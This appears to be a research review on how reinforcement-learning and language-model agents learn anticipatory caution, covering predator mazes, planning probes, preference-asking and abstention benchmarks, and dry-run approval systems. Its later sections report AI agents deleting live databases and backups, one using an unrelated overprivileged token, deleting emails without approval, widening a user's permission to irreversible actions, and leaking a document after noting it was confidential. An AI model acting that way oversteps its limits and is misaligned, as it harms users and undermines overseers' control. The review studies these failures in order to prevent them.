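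The agent resembled the mice less closely than the averages suggest. The mice's run lengths varied far more, with a standard deviation of 10.4 steps against the agent's 6.2. The overlap figure measures whether the agent and the mice visited the same places, not how often, and the researchers pooled data from two modified agents, which probably widened the range of places visited. Training was also unstable, and caution appeared only with particular settings. Han and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

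### Whether rushing was a mistake

The researchers conclude that standard agents lack an instinct for self-preservation. But rushing may have been the right choice for the reward they set. If every run ends either at the goal or in a capture, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time averages a reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 before discounting. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, a 14-step run is worth about 3.5% less than a 7-step run. Waiting would therefore increase the average reward if it raised the success rate from 80% to just over 81%.

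That is a small improvement, so the agent was under little pressure to hurry. Rushing was right only if waiting would have prevented very few captures. That is possible, because the mice that Lai and colleagues studied ran nearly three times as fast as the robot, and the simulation kept the speeds in proportion, so the agent could often dodge the robot after seeing it. The modified agent's success rate would help settle the question, but Han and colleagues don't report it. If it was still about 80%, the agent had learned to take twice as long without succeeding more often.

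The mice may also have had more to lose. Lai and colleagues point out that, for all a mouse knows, the robot has a lethal bite. Multiplying the penalty by 200 gives the agent similar stakes, because one capture then cancels out 200 successes. Crossing has a positive expected reward only if the agent succeeds more than 99.5% of the time. Refusing to cross isn't safe either, since the robot may search the entrance. The modified agent therefore had a different goal from the standard one, and that goal calls for more caution.

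### Waiting without watching

An agent that waits may not be trying to find anything out. Variance in value across actions measures how much the agent expects its choice to matter, not how much it doesn't know. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be blocking either of two routes, and the agent gains 1 on the open route and loses 1 on the blocked one. If the agent can't see the robot, it values both routes at 0, so the variance is zero even though it doesn't know which route is open. Once it sees the robot, it values the routes at +1 and −1, so the variance is 1 even though it has nothing left to find out.

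The penalty can even discourage the agent from looking. If the blocked route gives a reward of −200, an agent that can't see the robot values each route at −99.5. Looking would let it take the open route and gain 1, an improvement of 100.5. But looking would also raise the variance of the two values to about 10,100. The researchers capped the variance at 1,000, so with α at 0.1 the penalty is 100, which cancels almost all the benefit of looking. With α at 0.2, the penalty doubles and the agent does better not to look. The effect may have been weaker in the maze, where the variance was taken over 400 possible moves instead of two routes.

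The researchers calculated the variance across both the 400 moves and five value networks, so part of it came from disagreement between the networks. Like the disagreement bonus, that part reflects what the agent hasn't yet learned about the maze in general, not whether it knows where the robot is in the current run.

The agent also couldn't make much use of what it saw while waiting. At each step it received ten numbers, including its own position, the direction it faced, the distance to the goal, and the robot's position if visible. Han and colleagues don't describe any memory of earlier steps. Without memory, the agent could learn to set off when the robot was in view and far away. But if the robot moved left and disappeared behind an obstacle, the agent would have no record of this and so no reason to go right.

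Training on recordings of the mice was a more direct way to get agents to wait. An algorithm called implicit Q-learning reproduced both the mice's routes and their pauses, while two similar algorithms reproduced only the routes. However, an agent can copy the pauses without learning their purpose.

The researchers also let ChatGPT-4 control the simulated mouse in a small number of runs. It wrote that it was "moving cautiously" but walked straight in. Its instructions didn't mention that it could stay still, and they included a sample answer that described moving towards the goal. ChatGPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial provides little evidence about current models.

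### Looking ahead without a planner

The maze agent rushed even though it had a planner, but other agents have learned to act with the future in mind without one. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduced ForageWorld, a simulated task in which an agent must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators that chase it on sight. The agent lives on a grid of 96 by 96 squares but sees only a 9 by 11 area. Food patches run out and refill slowly, and every episode has a new map. The agent has a recurrent network for memory but no model of the world to plan with.

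An agent that dies in this task loses all the reward it could still have earned. The agent earns at most 0.5 per step, when its health, food, water and energy are all above half, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a long and healthy life is worth up to 50. By comparison, the standard agent in the maze lost 1 when it was captured.

At the start of an episode, the agents explored in widening loops that returned to the starting point. Later they moved more directly between food patches they had already found. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in an article titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, write that they hadn't expected such structured exploration, because the agents weren't rewarded for exploring. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

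The agents also showed some caution about dangers out of sight. In 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit, five agents tended to avoid patches where they had met more predators. The researchers examined each decision 50 steps before the agent ate, when it would often have been too far away to see the patch. But the effect was small. In their statistical model, past predators had a weight of 0.09, compared with 0.53 for the number of cows seen there and 0.60 for how recently the agent had visited. The researchers tested only memory of past danger, not whether an agent checks for predators before entering an unfamiliar patch.

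The evidence that these agents plan is also open to doubt. The researchers could estimate from an agent's memory where it would be 50 to 100 steps later, but they had trained it to report its current position. Without that training, the estimates were no better than chance, though the agent's movements changed little. If an agent's memory contains its current position and the agent is heading for a familiar patch, its future position is fairly predictable, whether or not it has compared alternatives.

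Sokoban provides stronger evidence of planning. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make it unsolvable with one bad push. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a model of the world. They tested it for planning in three ways:

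- They trained simple classifiers to read the network's activity. For each square, these could predict which way the agent would next enter it and which way it would next push a box off it.
- They made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move. The plan they could read from the network became more accurate as it waited.
- They altered the network's activity to favour a longer route. The agent took that route in up to 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% when they made random changes of similar size to the same layer.

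Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. The network extends planned routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can take its place.

A network can therefore learn to foresee the consequences of a move before reaching a point of no return. But a Sokoban player sees the whole board and the result of every move is certain, so the network never has to allow for a hidden danger or look for one. Dangers are hidden in ForageWorld, but the evidence that agents there remember food is better than the evidence that they anticipate predators. Neither result explains why the maze agent rushed, but together they suggest that the lack of a suitable reward or memory is a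 more likely cause than a general inability of trained agents to look ahead.

### Caution in unfamiliar situations

An agent may also need caution because it has never met a situation like the present one. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time. They wanted an agent to work out for itself which actions were cautious, without a list of safe ones. Their method has four steps:

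1. Train many neural networks to predict rewards from the same past experience, each with different starting settings.
2. Draw N of these networks at random and find the k that predict the lowest total reward for the agent's current policy.
3. Adjust the policy to do better according to those k networks.
4. Repeat with newly drawn networks.

The networks' predictions are similar in familiar situations and often differ in new ones. An agent that plans for the few most pessimistic predictions is therefore cautious mainly where its experience leaves the outcome unclear.

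In the first test, an agent saw handwritten digits and earned a reward of 1 for each one it named correctly. It could also ask for help, which always earned 0.25. Suppose some of the networks predict a reward of 1 for answering "7" on a new image and the rest predict 0. If the agent must commit to one answer, the expected value of "7" under different settings is as follows:

| Share of networks that favour "7" | All 10 of 10 | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 | Worst 1 of 20 |
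|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The agent should ask for help wherever the value is below 0.25. At the most cautious setting, it asks even when 90% of the networks agree.

The researchers then showed the trained agents pictures of clothing. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time. The most cautious agent asked for help 89% of the time with clothing, 68% with letters, and only 2% with new digits. The letters it tried to name mostly looked like digits, such as "o" and "s". When it had to find one policy for all the clothing images together, it asked for help only 29% of the time. A network's predictions may be pessimistic for one image and optimistic for another, so even the worst network's predictions are less pessimistic when averaged over all the images.

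In another version, help was available only when the image contained a signal, and asking without the signal earned the worst possible reward. The cautious agents asked for help often when it was available and never when it wasn't, so they had not simply learned that one action is always safe. But with networks trained on only 1% of the digits, planning for the worst case no longer made the agent ask for help more often, because the networks had not yet learned that help was reliable.

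A simple driving game comes closer to the delivery robot's problem. The car could see two spaces ahead but travel three at a time, so it could enter a space it had not seen. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road during training, but also on the road during the test. Ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed. The cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds.

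The researchers gave the agents the correct chances of obstacles appearing, so the agents were uncertain only about how bad a collision on the road would be. None of the tests required an agent to gather information. Asking for help earned a fixed reward and taught the agent nothing about the image. A delivery robot trained this way might slow down in its first snowfall, but an ordinary blind corner is familiar, so its networks will probably make similar predictions about it and the method will add no caution.

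### Predicting collisions before they are close

A designer can also train an agent to predict danger directly. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter*, did this with a drone flying among moving obstacles. If p is an obstacle's position relative to the drone and v its relative velocity, the two will be closest after

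t = −(p · v) ÷ |v|²

seconds, provided that neither changes course. If d is the distance between them at that moment and r the distance the drone should keep, the risk is

e^(−αt) × (1 − d ÷ r)²

when d is less than r, and zero otherwise. Suppose a pedestrian is 6 m ahead of the drone and 0.5 m to one side, and the gap ahead is closing at 4 m/s. They will pass 0.5 m apart in 1.5 seconds. If r is 1 m and α is 1, the risk is 0.06. By the time the pedestrian is 2 m ahead, it has risen to 0.15.

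The simulator supplies the true positions and speeds as privileged information. The drone's network learns to use the last 15 depth images to predict the risk in each of 34 horizontal directions, and the policy uses these predictions to choose a velocity. The training reward also falls as the highest true risk rises, so the drone benefits from moving aside early.

| Version of the drone's controller | Success among 25 fixed and 25 moving obstacles | Success among 35 moving obstacles |
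|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55% | 50% |
| Without risk prediction | 40% | 30% |
| Without the part that combines images over time | 50% | 20% |

Each figure comes from only 20 flights, so the difference between 55% and 40% is three flights. But the complete version did best in both settings, and on its successful flights it kept farther from the nearest obstacle. The results suggest that predicting risk helps, although the drone still failed on nearly half its flights and is not yet safe in such dense traffic.

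The drone anticipated where visible obstacles were going, but in a real-world test it did not slow down before a pedestrian stepped out of a blind spot. Once the pedestrian appeared, it braked hard to a hover and then flew around them. The reaction was good, and Mei and colleagues present it as a sign of agility.

The same training might teach a robot to be cautious about dangers it cannot see. The true risk map, as described, covers every moving obstacle, including those hidden behind others. If a cyclist were behind 10% of blind corners and posed a risk of 0.4, a network trained to minimise its squared error would learn to predict a risk of 0.04 at every such corner. The drone had little chance to learn this because its simulated obstacles moved back and forth between random points. A designer would have to build the link between walls and emerging cyclists into the simulator and check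 that the policy responds to such a low predicted risk.

### When caution goes too far

An agent can also learn to be too cautious, which may be hard to undo because the agent stops learning about whatever it avoids. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan and colleagues studied this in simulated mazes with painful squares. Their agent combined an ordinary reinforcement learner with a separate fear system, which recorded where the agent had been hurt and pushed it to withdraw. A weight between 0 and 1 set the fear system's influence.

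In the first maze, raising the weight to 0.5 reduced pain but increased the number of steps to the goal. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures. It avoided the area around painful squares so strongly that it wandered for a long time before finding the goal, and because its moves sometimes went wrong at random, the extra wandering exposed it to more pain. In another maze, a larger reward lay beyond a painful stretch, and the agents that avoided pain more strongly learned less about the reward's value because they rarely went there.

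Letting the weight depend on how wrong the agent's recent predictions had been worked better. The agent was fearful at first and became less so as it learned the maze. It was almost as safe as the agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 and reached the goal in far fewer steps. A similar model also best matched people's choices and reaction times in a virtual-reality task with mild electric shocks.

This adjustment could be dangerous for the delivery robot. If its caution depends on recent surprises, it will become less cautious after a run of empty streets. Suppose each new corner counts for 10% of its running average of surprise. After 20 uneventful corners, the average falls to 12% of its earlier value, even though the next street is as likely as ever to contain a cyclist. The robot's caution should depend on how much of the street it can see and how often cyclists come out of such streets, rather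 than on recent surprises.

The designer needs to choose the size of the penalty with similar care. If the robot loses 1 point for slowing down and 100 for a crash that slowing down would prevent, it should slow down whenever the chance of that crash is above 1%. If the designer multiplies the crash penalty by 200, the threshold drops to 0.005%, and the robot may crawl past streets where it can already see that nobody is coming. Han and colleagues found that too large a variance penalty made their agent overly cautious, while it still took risks if the penalty was too small.

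Replaying bad encounters more often can also make the robot overestimate danger. If 5% of its experiences are crashes but half of those it learns from are, it may learn to value a corner as if half the trips past it ended in a crash. A designer can correct for this by reducing the weight of each replayed crash in proportion to how much crashes are oversampled. The robot then still learns about rare crashes sooner, without overestimating how often they happen.

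## Language-model agents that ask and check ahead

A language-model agent works through text and tools, so it gathers information differently from a robot. It can ask the user a question, search for a document, read a file before changing it, or do a dry run (trying a command somewhere harmless first). In an example from *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an agent has to pay a bonus to Sarah but should ask which Sarah the user means before it submits the payment.

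Reaction latency matters little for these agents, because a payment form stays open until the agent acts. The irreversible step is usually the agent's own action, such as sending money or deleting a file. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes several cases. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club relied on an out-of-date record of the company's cloud infrastructure and ran a command that deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. In April, an agent at PocketOS ran into a login problem during a test task, found an access token with overly broad permissions in an unrelated file, and deleted the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. In both cases the hosting provider recovered the data from its own copies. Neither agent faced a pressing deadline, so both had time to check what they were about to delete and where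 the backups were.

An agent's deadline for getting quick answers is when the user goes offline. Suppose the agent has a job to do overnight, and a wrong guess about what the user wants would take ten hours to fix. In the afternoon, the user can answer a question in one minute, so asking is worthwhile if the agent has more than a 0.17% chance of guessing wrong. At midnight, the agent would have to wait eight hours for the answer, so asking is worthwhile only if that chance is above 80%.

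### Asking before the user goes offline

ATRBench, which Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Ask Now, Use Later*, tests whether agents ask about users' preferences before needing them. Its 20 simulated users have 284 standing preferences in total, which they don't volunteer. For example, one user avoids crowded or loud events. An agent that never finds this out may accept an invitation to such an event while the user is away.

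The test has four steps:

1. The agent does everyday tasks, such as travel bookings and scheduling, while the user is online. There are 568 of these sessions, two for each preference. The tasks don't require the preferences, but the agent can ask about them.
2. When the agent asks about a standing preference, a language model checks whether the question matches a hidden one. If it does, the simulated user answers. Otherwise the user deflects the question.
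3. The agent keeps the transcripts of all its sessions with that user.
4. The user goes offline, and the agent does one new task for each preference. A program checks whether its first relevant decision respects the preference.

Each preference goes against what a helpful agent would probably do by default. The researchers kept a test task only if agents that knew the preference usually passed and agents that didn't know it usually failed.

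Eight models were tested under four conditions: no guidance, a reminder that they could ask about lasting preferences, an instruction to ask once per session, and being told the relevant preference.

| Model | No guidance | Reminder | Must ask | Given the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 15.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 91.0% |
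| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.1% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.3% | 19.4% | 25.3% | 93.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4% | 21.3% | 18.2% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0% | 21.2% | 23.9% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7% | 23.2% | 26.5% | 93.0% |

Supplying the preference raised accuracy by 62.1 to 76.6 points. Neither the reminder nor the instruction achieved more than 15.5% of that gain for any model.

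A low score could mean that an agent doesn't ask, asks about the wrong things or fails to use the answers, so ATRBench measures each of these separately. The main difficulty was knowing what to ask. With only the reminder, six of the eight models asked at most one question every seven sessions. With the instruction, seven of the eight asked about once per session, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden preference, and they uncovered less than 16% of the preferences. The four models that asked at least occasionally after the reminder respected 78% to 100% of the preferences they had learned.

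Some of that difficulty comes from the benchmark. For 28% of the preferences, none of the user's online sessions involved the kind of action the preference governs, so the agent had few cues to ask about them. Each question could also reveal only one preference, while a real person might answer an open question with several, or mention a preference unasked. Every preference in the benchmark runs against the default, but many of a real user's wishes are ordinary, so the scores without guidance probably understate how often an agent would suit a real user. The models date from around December 2025 to May 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

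### Questions that pay off over many tasks

ATRBench doesn't deduct anything for questions, so it can't show how many are worth asking. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, put a price on them. They define the value of asking about a preference as

expected gain over all later tasks − effort of answering − risk of disclosing it

Suppose asking a question lowers an agent's reward by 0.15, and the answer raises the reward by 0.05 on each task that uses it. An agent that considers only the current task will never ask, because it would lose 0.10. Over four tasks, though, the answer adds 0.20, so asking once is worthwhile. An agent in the Tiger problem makes a similar mistake if it values each listen separately.

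The researchers tested this with 180 simulated users, each with ten tasks. An agent that asked nothing averaged 6.29 points. One that asked about everything did its tasks better, scoring 7.26, but fell to 4.92 after the penalty for its questions. An agent that asked whatever a language model rated most worth knowing scored 5.63, also worse than asking nothing. An agent that asked only when the current task justified it scored 6.66, and one that also took later tasks into account scored 6.76. The difference between these two scores is small enough to be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the penalties the researchers chose. If the penalty for every question were 60% smaller, asking about everything would beat asking nothing.

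The difference was clearer for preferences that were worth learning only because the agent would use them repeatedly. Across 20 tasks, the agent that considered only the current task asked about 5% of these preferences, while the agent that also considered later tasks asked about 80%. The second agent probably asked too often, since a planner that knew the future asked about only 45%.

That planner never asked about any of these preferences before the first task that used it. It didn't need to, because the user was always available to answer. An agent can count future tasks to decide whether a question is worth asking, but it needs to ask early only if the user may be unavailable later. The agents in this test ran on a small model, Qwen3-8B, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's leading models choose their questions.

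### Training agents to keep looking

In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a method called SAFARI to train agents to explore. SAFARI addresses two problems they found in a simulated online shop, where an agent has to buy a product that fits a description.

The demonstrations usually used to train agents contain almost no exploring. In recordings of human shoppers, only 0.1% of actions were going back or opening the next page of results, so an agent that copies them learns to choose from the first page. Reinforcement learning then doesn't correct this, because an agent that never opens the next page can't discover that doing so helps. In three agents trained this way, exploring still made up about 1% or less of their actions.

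SAFARI tackles the problems in two stages:

1. A larger model, GPT-4o, produces demonstrations that include the search. It records its actions as a tree with notes, marks dead ends, and goes back to try other branches. If it runs short of steps, it can return to a product that was nearly right. The researchers pick the best attempt at each task after a small penalty for every step, and the smaller model learns from those that fully succeed.
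2. The smaller model learns when exploring is worthwhile. From the same point in a task, the training program compares its next action with GPT-4o's. A separate agent finishes the task several times after each action, and the smaller model learns to prefer the one that led to better results.

The second stage credits an action, such as opening the next page, for a better purchase several steps later. Both stages improved the results. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, SAFARI averaged 0.72 out of 1 in the shop, compared with 0.63 without the second stage, 0.66 with ordinary demonstrations, and 0.70 for the best rival method. SAFARI also led on database queries (0.73 against 0.67) and simulated science experiments (0.61 against 0.57), and its lead was larger with Mistral 7B, another small model.

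The researchers then divided the shopping tasks by how well that rival had done on them.

| Shopping tasks | Number | Rival's score | SAFARI's score | SAFARI's average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 4.95 |
| Medium | 74 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 5.41 |
| Hard | 44 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 6.20 |
| All | 198 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 5.40 |

They conclude that exploring helps most on hard tasks and can get in the way on easy ones. That is plausible, but the grouping exaggerates the pattern. A task counted as easy only if the rival scored perfectly, so SAFARI could not do better there, and any bad luck the rival had on the hard tasks makes SAFARI look better. The rise in steps is more informative. SAFARI searched longer when a good match was harder to find, while the rival took about four steps at every difficulty.

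### Looking for what nobody requested

*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service example in which a customer wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 but can't remember the order number or the email address on the account. One agent asked for these details sixteen times and never changed the boots. A trained version of the same model searched the store's records by name and ZIP code and found the account, then the order, then size-8 boots in the same material.

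Levy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of proactivity. Horizontal proactivity means looking up things the agent can already name, such as an account. Vertical proactivity means following up what it has just found, such as an order listed in that account. They measure both with questions that can be answered only by combining several documents. For each question, a "need graph" lists the required pieces of evidence and shows which ones the agent must find before it can know to look for others. An agent's score depends on how much of the evidence it retrieves, and a separate measure tracks whether it stops at the right time.

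Training returns to a point in an earlier search, tries eight different questions there and continues each search to the end. The agent learns to prefer the question that led to all the evidence sooner. This favours starting a long chain of searches early, while there are still enough searches left to finish it.

After the same number of searches, the trained model found more of the evidence than the untrained one on all three sets of questions: 89.5% against 78.3%, 85.5% against 78.4%, and 93.1% against 88.2%. It also beat a model 15 times larger on two of the three sets, though Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than the trained model on the set with the longest chains. The extra evidence did not measurably improve the final answers. Without further training, the model also completed about a third of 25 retail customer-service tasks with simulated customers, up from about an eighth, and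 asked fewer questions.

Teaching the agent when to stop was harder. The table gives results on the development tasks from the set with the longest chains.

| Training | Stops when it has everything | Continues when something is missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 96% |
| Choosing the better question | 99% | 86% |
| Also preferring to ask while evidence is missing | 43% | 94% |

These rates are per decision, so small differences compound. If an agent needs three more searches and each decision is independent, a rate of 86% means it will make all three 64% of the time, while a rate of 94% raises that to 83%. The final version therefore makes some unnecessary searches in order to miss fewer necessary ones.

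### Knowing when a search is complete

Outside a benchmark, nobody supplies a list of what the agent should find, so it has to estimate what is missing. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the opening summary of a Wikipedia article or a survey of machine-learning research and had them search for the rest. Each search returned every passage close enough in meaning to the query. The best agents found 42.5% of the passages in the Wikipedia articles and 29.2% in the surveys.

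Keeping a full record of earlier searches made the agents do worse. With Qwen3-235B, for example, the agent found 27.5% of the Wikipedia passages when it kept everything and 41.0% when it kept one copy of each passage. The researchers suggest that the repeated text overloaded the models, whose later queries also became less varied.

The agents estimated their own progress poorly. In a separate test, each model saw part of a document and estimated what share it had. Four of the six models made larger errors than if they had always guessed the average share. All six overestimated when they had almost none of the document, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often reported that it was nearly finished. The six were small or older models, so newer ones may do better.

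The researchers corrected the estimates with conformal prediction. This statistical method compares a model's estimates with the truth on a set of test cases and finds a margin, q, that covers 90% of the errors. If the model later estimates that it has found a share c, the true share should lie between c − q and c + q about 90% of the time, provided the new cases resemble the test cases. An agent can then stop once c − q reaches the completeness it needs.

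For the best model, q was 0.38. Even if that model were sure it had found everything, the correction would guarantee only 62%, so an agent that needed 90% would never stop. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, q was 0.74, and the maximum guarantee was 26%. The correction accounts for errors in the models' estimates, but those estimates were too rough for it to provide a useful stopping rule.

### Checking before an irreversible action

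In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should, using a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing approval tool or two records that disagree, which means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

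The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of task pairs, with Claude Opus 4.7 just behind. On average, the models acted correctly 81% of the time but held back correctly only 59%. They were no more likely to hold back when the task involved changing something, such as deleting a file, than when it involved only a report. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

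In tasks where a warning appeared only after the agent had started work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the warning. GPT-5.4 noted that a document was confidential and then produced its contents anyway. ChatGPT-4 did something similar in the mouse maze, where it wrote about caution and then walked straight in. More checks will help such agents only if training also makes them act on what they find.

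Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, tested coding agents in realistic project folders. In 186 of the 716 tasks, a harmless request could be met in a safe or a risky way, such as changing one part of a database or resetting all of it. On average, the 13 models caused harm in 68% of runs on these tasks, not counting runs in which they failed or refused needlessly. In another 241 tasks, a project file contained a warning that made the obvious action unsafe, and the average rose to 82.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate over the whole benchmark, at 54.7%. In 9% of its harmful runs, it recognised the danger only after doing the damage.

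These rates don't apply to everyday work, because every task contained a hazard. The published measures also don't separate agents that never read the warning from those that read it and carried on. The models in both benchmarks have successors, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

A dry run can catch harm that is hard to see in the text of a command. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that first runs each command in a copy of the workspace. A separate model reviews the changes and accepts or rejects them. If it rejects them, the system restores the copy and sends the agent the reason. On SABER, this cut harmful outcomes to 6.7%, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing approval systems. On another benchmark, it blocked only 1% of safe tasks that resembled dangerous ones. However, restoring the copy can't undo actions outside the workspace,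 such as sending an email, so those need a different check.

A dry run can also do damage if the agent is wrong about what the test will affect. In a case from *V³AST-Bench* (2026), an agent suspected that a renaming tool created junk files, so it tried the tool on copies in a temporary folder. The tool was written to put ten junk files in the real workspace wherever it ran. The agent checked only the copies and concluded that the tool had no side effects. It still decided not to use the tool on the original files, but the test had already put junk files in the workspace.

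### What asking costs the user

An agent that asks before every action will annoy its user, who may start approving everything without reading. It can ask less often by focusing on actions that are hard to undo. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five levels of reversibility and used the levels to decide when to request approval. On recorded runs, their system stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. It added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

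The right level also depends on details that a fixed list can miss. Waghmare and Sufi found that whether a user could recover a file depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since. Deleting a file matters little if there is a recent backup, so an agent that checks for one may not need to ask the user.

Users who tire of questions may tell an agent to stop asking, and the agent can apply that instruction too broadly. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told an agent not to ask before deleting a file the user had added that morning. The agent saved a note that the user preferred action to confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". Permission to skip a question should cover only similar actions with similar stakes. An agent can also lose an instruction to ask first. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes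 an agent that deleted a user's emails without approval. The user believed that the agent had lost her instruction to wait when it summarised a long conversation. A system can avoid depending on the agent's summary by storing such instructions separately from the conversation and checking them before each deletion.

Delay is easier to reduce. An agent can ask its questions together while the user is present and do the work that doesn't depend on the answers while it waits. It can also look in records it already has permission to read, as the customer-service agent did.

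That saves the user's time but may not protect their privacy, since the agent may read more than the task needs. Wu, Zou and colleagues warn that an agent trained to ask questions for future use could become intrusive or keep information longer than people expect. They recommend letting users update and delete stored preferences. Deleting the original answer may not be enough. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a case in which an agent stores a private code, writes a summary that repeats it, and can still recover the code after the user deletes the first message. An agent that asks early has to keep the answer until it is needed, so its designer should make sure that deleting the answer also removes every summary based on it.

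## Measuring anticipatory caution

After training an agent to look early, a designer still has to check whether it does. Success rate is a poor measure of this. In the predator maze, the agent that never waited succeeded almost as often as the mice. Slowness is also a poor measure, since a robot may pass a corner slowly either because it expects a cyclist or because it moves slowly everywhere.

An assessment of a car's caution depends on which moments one measures, as a collision in California illustrates. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. In a statement quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo said that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The Washington Times (2026) reports Waymo's estimate that a human driver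 would have hit the child at 14 mph. These figures describe the car's reaction to the child. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

A small difference in approach speed can matter a great deal in such a case. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph over some distance could stop completely over the same distance from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. This calculation is rough because a slower car would also have arrived later, when the child was somewhere else. It doesn't settle what speed was right for that street, but a test that starts timing when the child appears can't be used to answer that question either.

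The table sets out a fuller test in seven steps. Some are standard in research on people and animals, while the others are proposals that still need to be validated on trained agents.

| Step | What it guards against | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record behaviour before any sign of danger | Mistaking a reaction for foresight | Established |
| 2. Compare scenes where a hidden danger is possible and impossible | Mistaking general timidity for caution | Established with drivers, though with loosely matched scenes |
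| 3. Compute lead time | Crediting looks that come too late | Biologists measure distances; converting them to lead time is a proposal |
| 4. Add a reaction delay | Success that depends on reflexes | Proposal |
| 5. Remove what the looks reveal | Looking without using the result | Proposal |
| 6. Vary the price of looking and the stakes | A fixed habit of looking | Theory supplies the standard; using it as a test of caution is a proposal |
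| 7. Repeat in unfamiliar settings | Memorised places and routines | Established |

### Before any sign of danger

Anticipatory caution is what an agent does in the "pre-encounter" phase, when it has entered a risky place but has not detected a threat. *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment* describes the scale of threat, developed in psychology in 1988, that begins with this phase. Later phases cover the time after an animal detects a predator and the attack itself.

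In a simulator, the tester can use the positions of the walls and sensors to calculate exactly when a cyclist first becomes detectable. The test should record the agent's speed, path, pauses and camera direction up to that moment. It shouldn't use the agent's own response to mark the moment, because an inattentive agent would respond late and so seem to have a longer pre-encounter phase.

This kind of caution can be uncommon even in people. In *Functional sophistication in human escape*, volunteers gathered fruit in virtual reality while various threats attacked them. They sought shelter when no threat was present in 16.2% of episodes in one experiment and 7.1% in another. A test with only a dozen trials could easily miss behaviour that rare.

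Posture can also reveal caution. In *Risking your Tail*, Shen and Dayan (2025) analysed recordings of 26 mice encountering an unfamiliar object in a familiar arena with no predator present. Initially, the mice approached nose first with their tails behind them, a posture the researchers count as cautious. Seventeen later approached more boldly, but the other nine never did.

This caution could mean that a mouse strongly expects a predator, or that it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Using their model, the researchers could not tell which from behaviour alone. A tester therefore can't conclude that a robot considers a cyclist likely just because it slows down.

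### The same scene with and without a hidden danger

The best-established test of the second step comes from driver training. In *Comparison of Trained and Untrained Novice Drivers' Gaze Behavior*, Pradhan, Pollatsek and Fisher tracked the eyes of 22 learner drivers in a simulator. In one scene, a truck stands in front of a pedestrian crossing and blocks the driver's view of anyone stepping out. A driver who anticipates a hidden pedestrian looks right while passing the truck. The researchers never had anyone step out, because that might have made drivers unusually watchful in later scenes.

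Half of the drivers had first taken a short computer course. It showed them road scenes from above, had them mark the places that could hide something important, and explained what they had missed.

| Drivers | Looked right when a danger could be hidden there | Looked right on ordinary stretches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 57.4% | 24.7% | 32.7 points |
| Untrained | 37.1% | 18.2% | 18.9 points |

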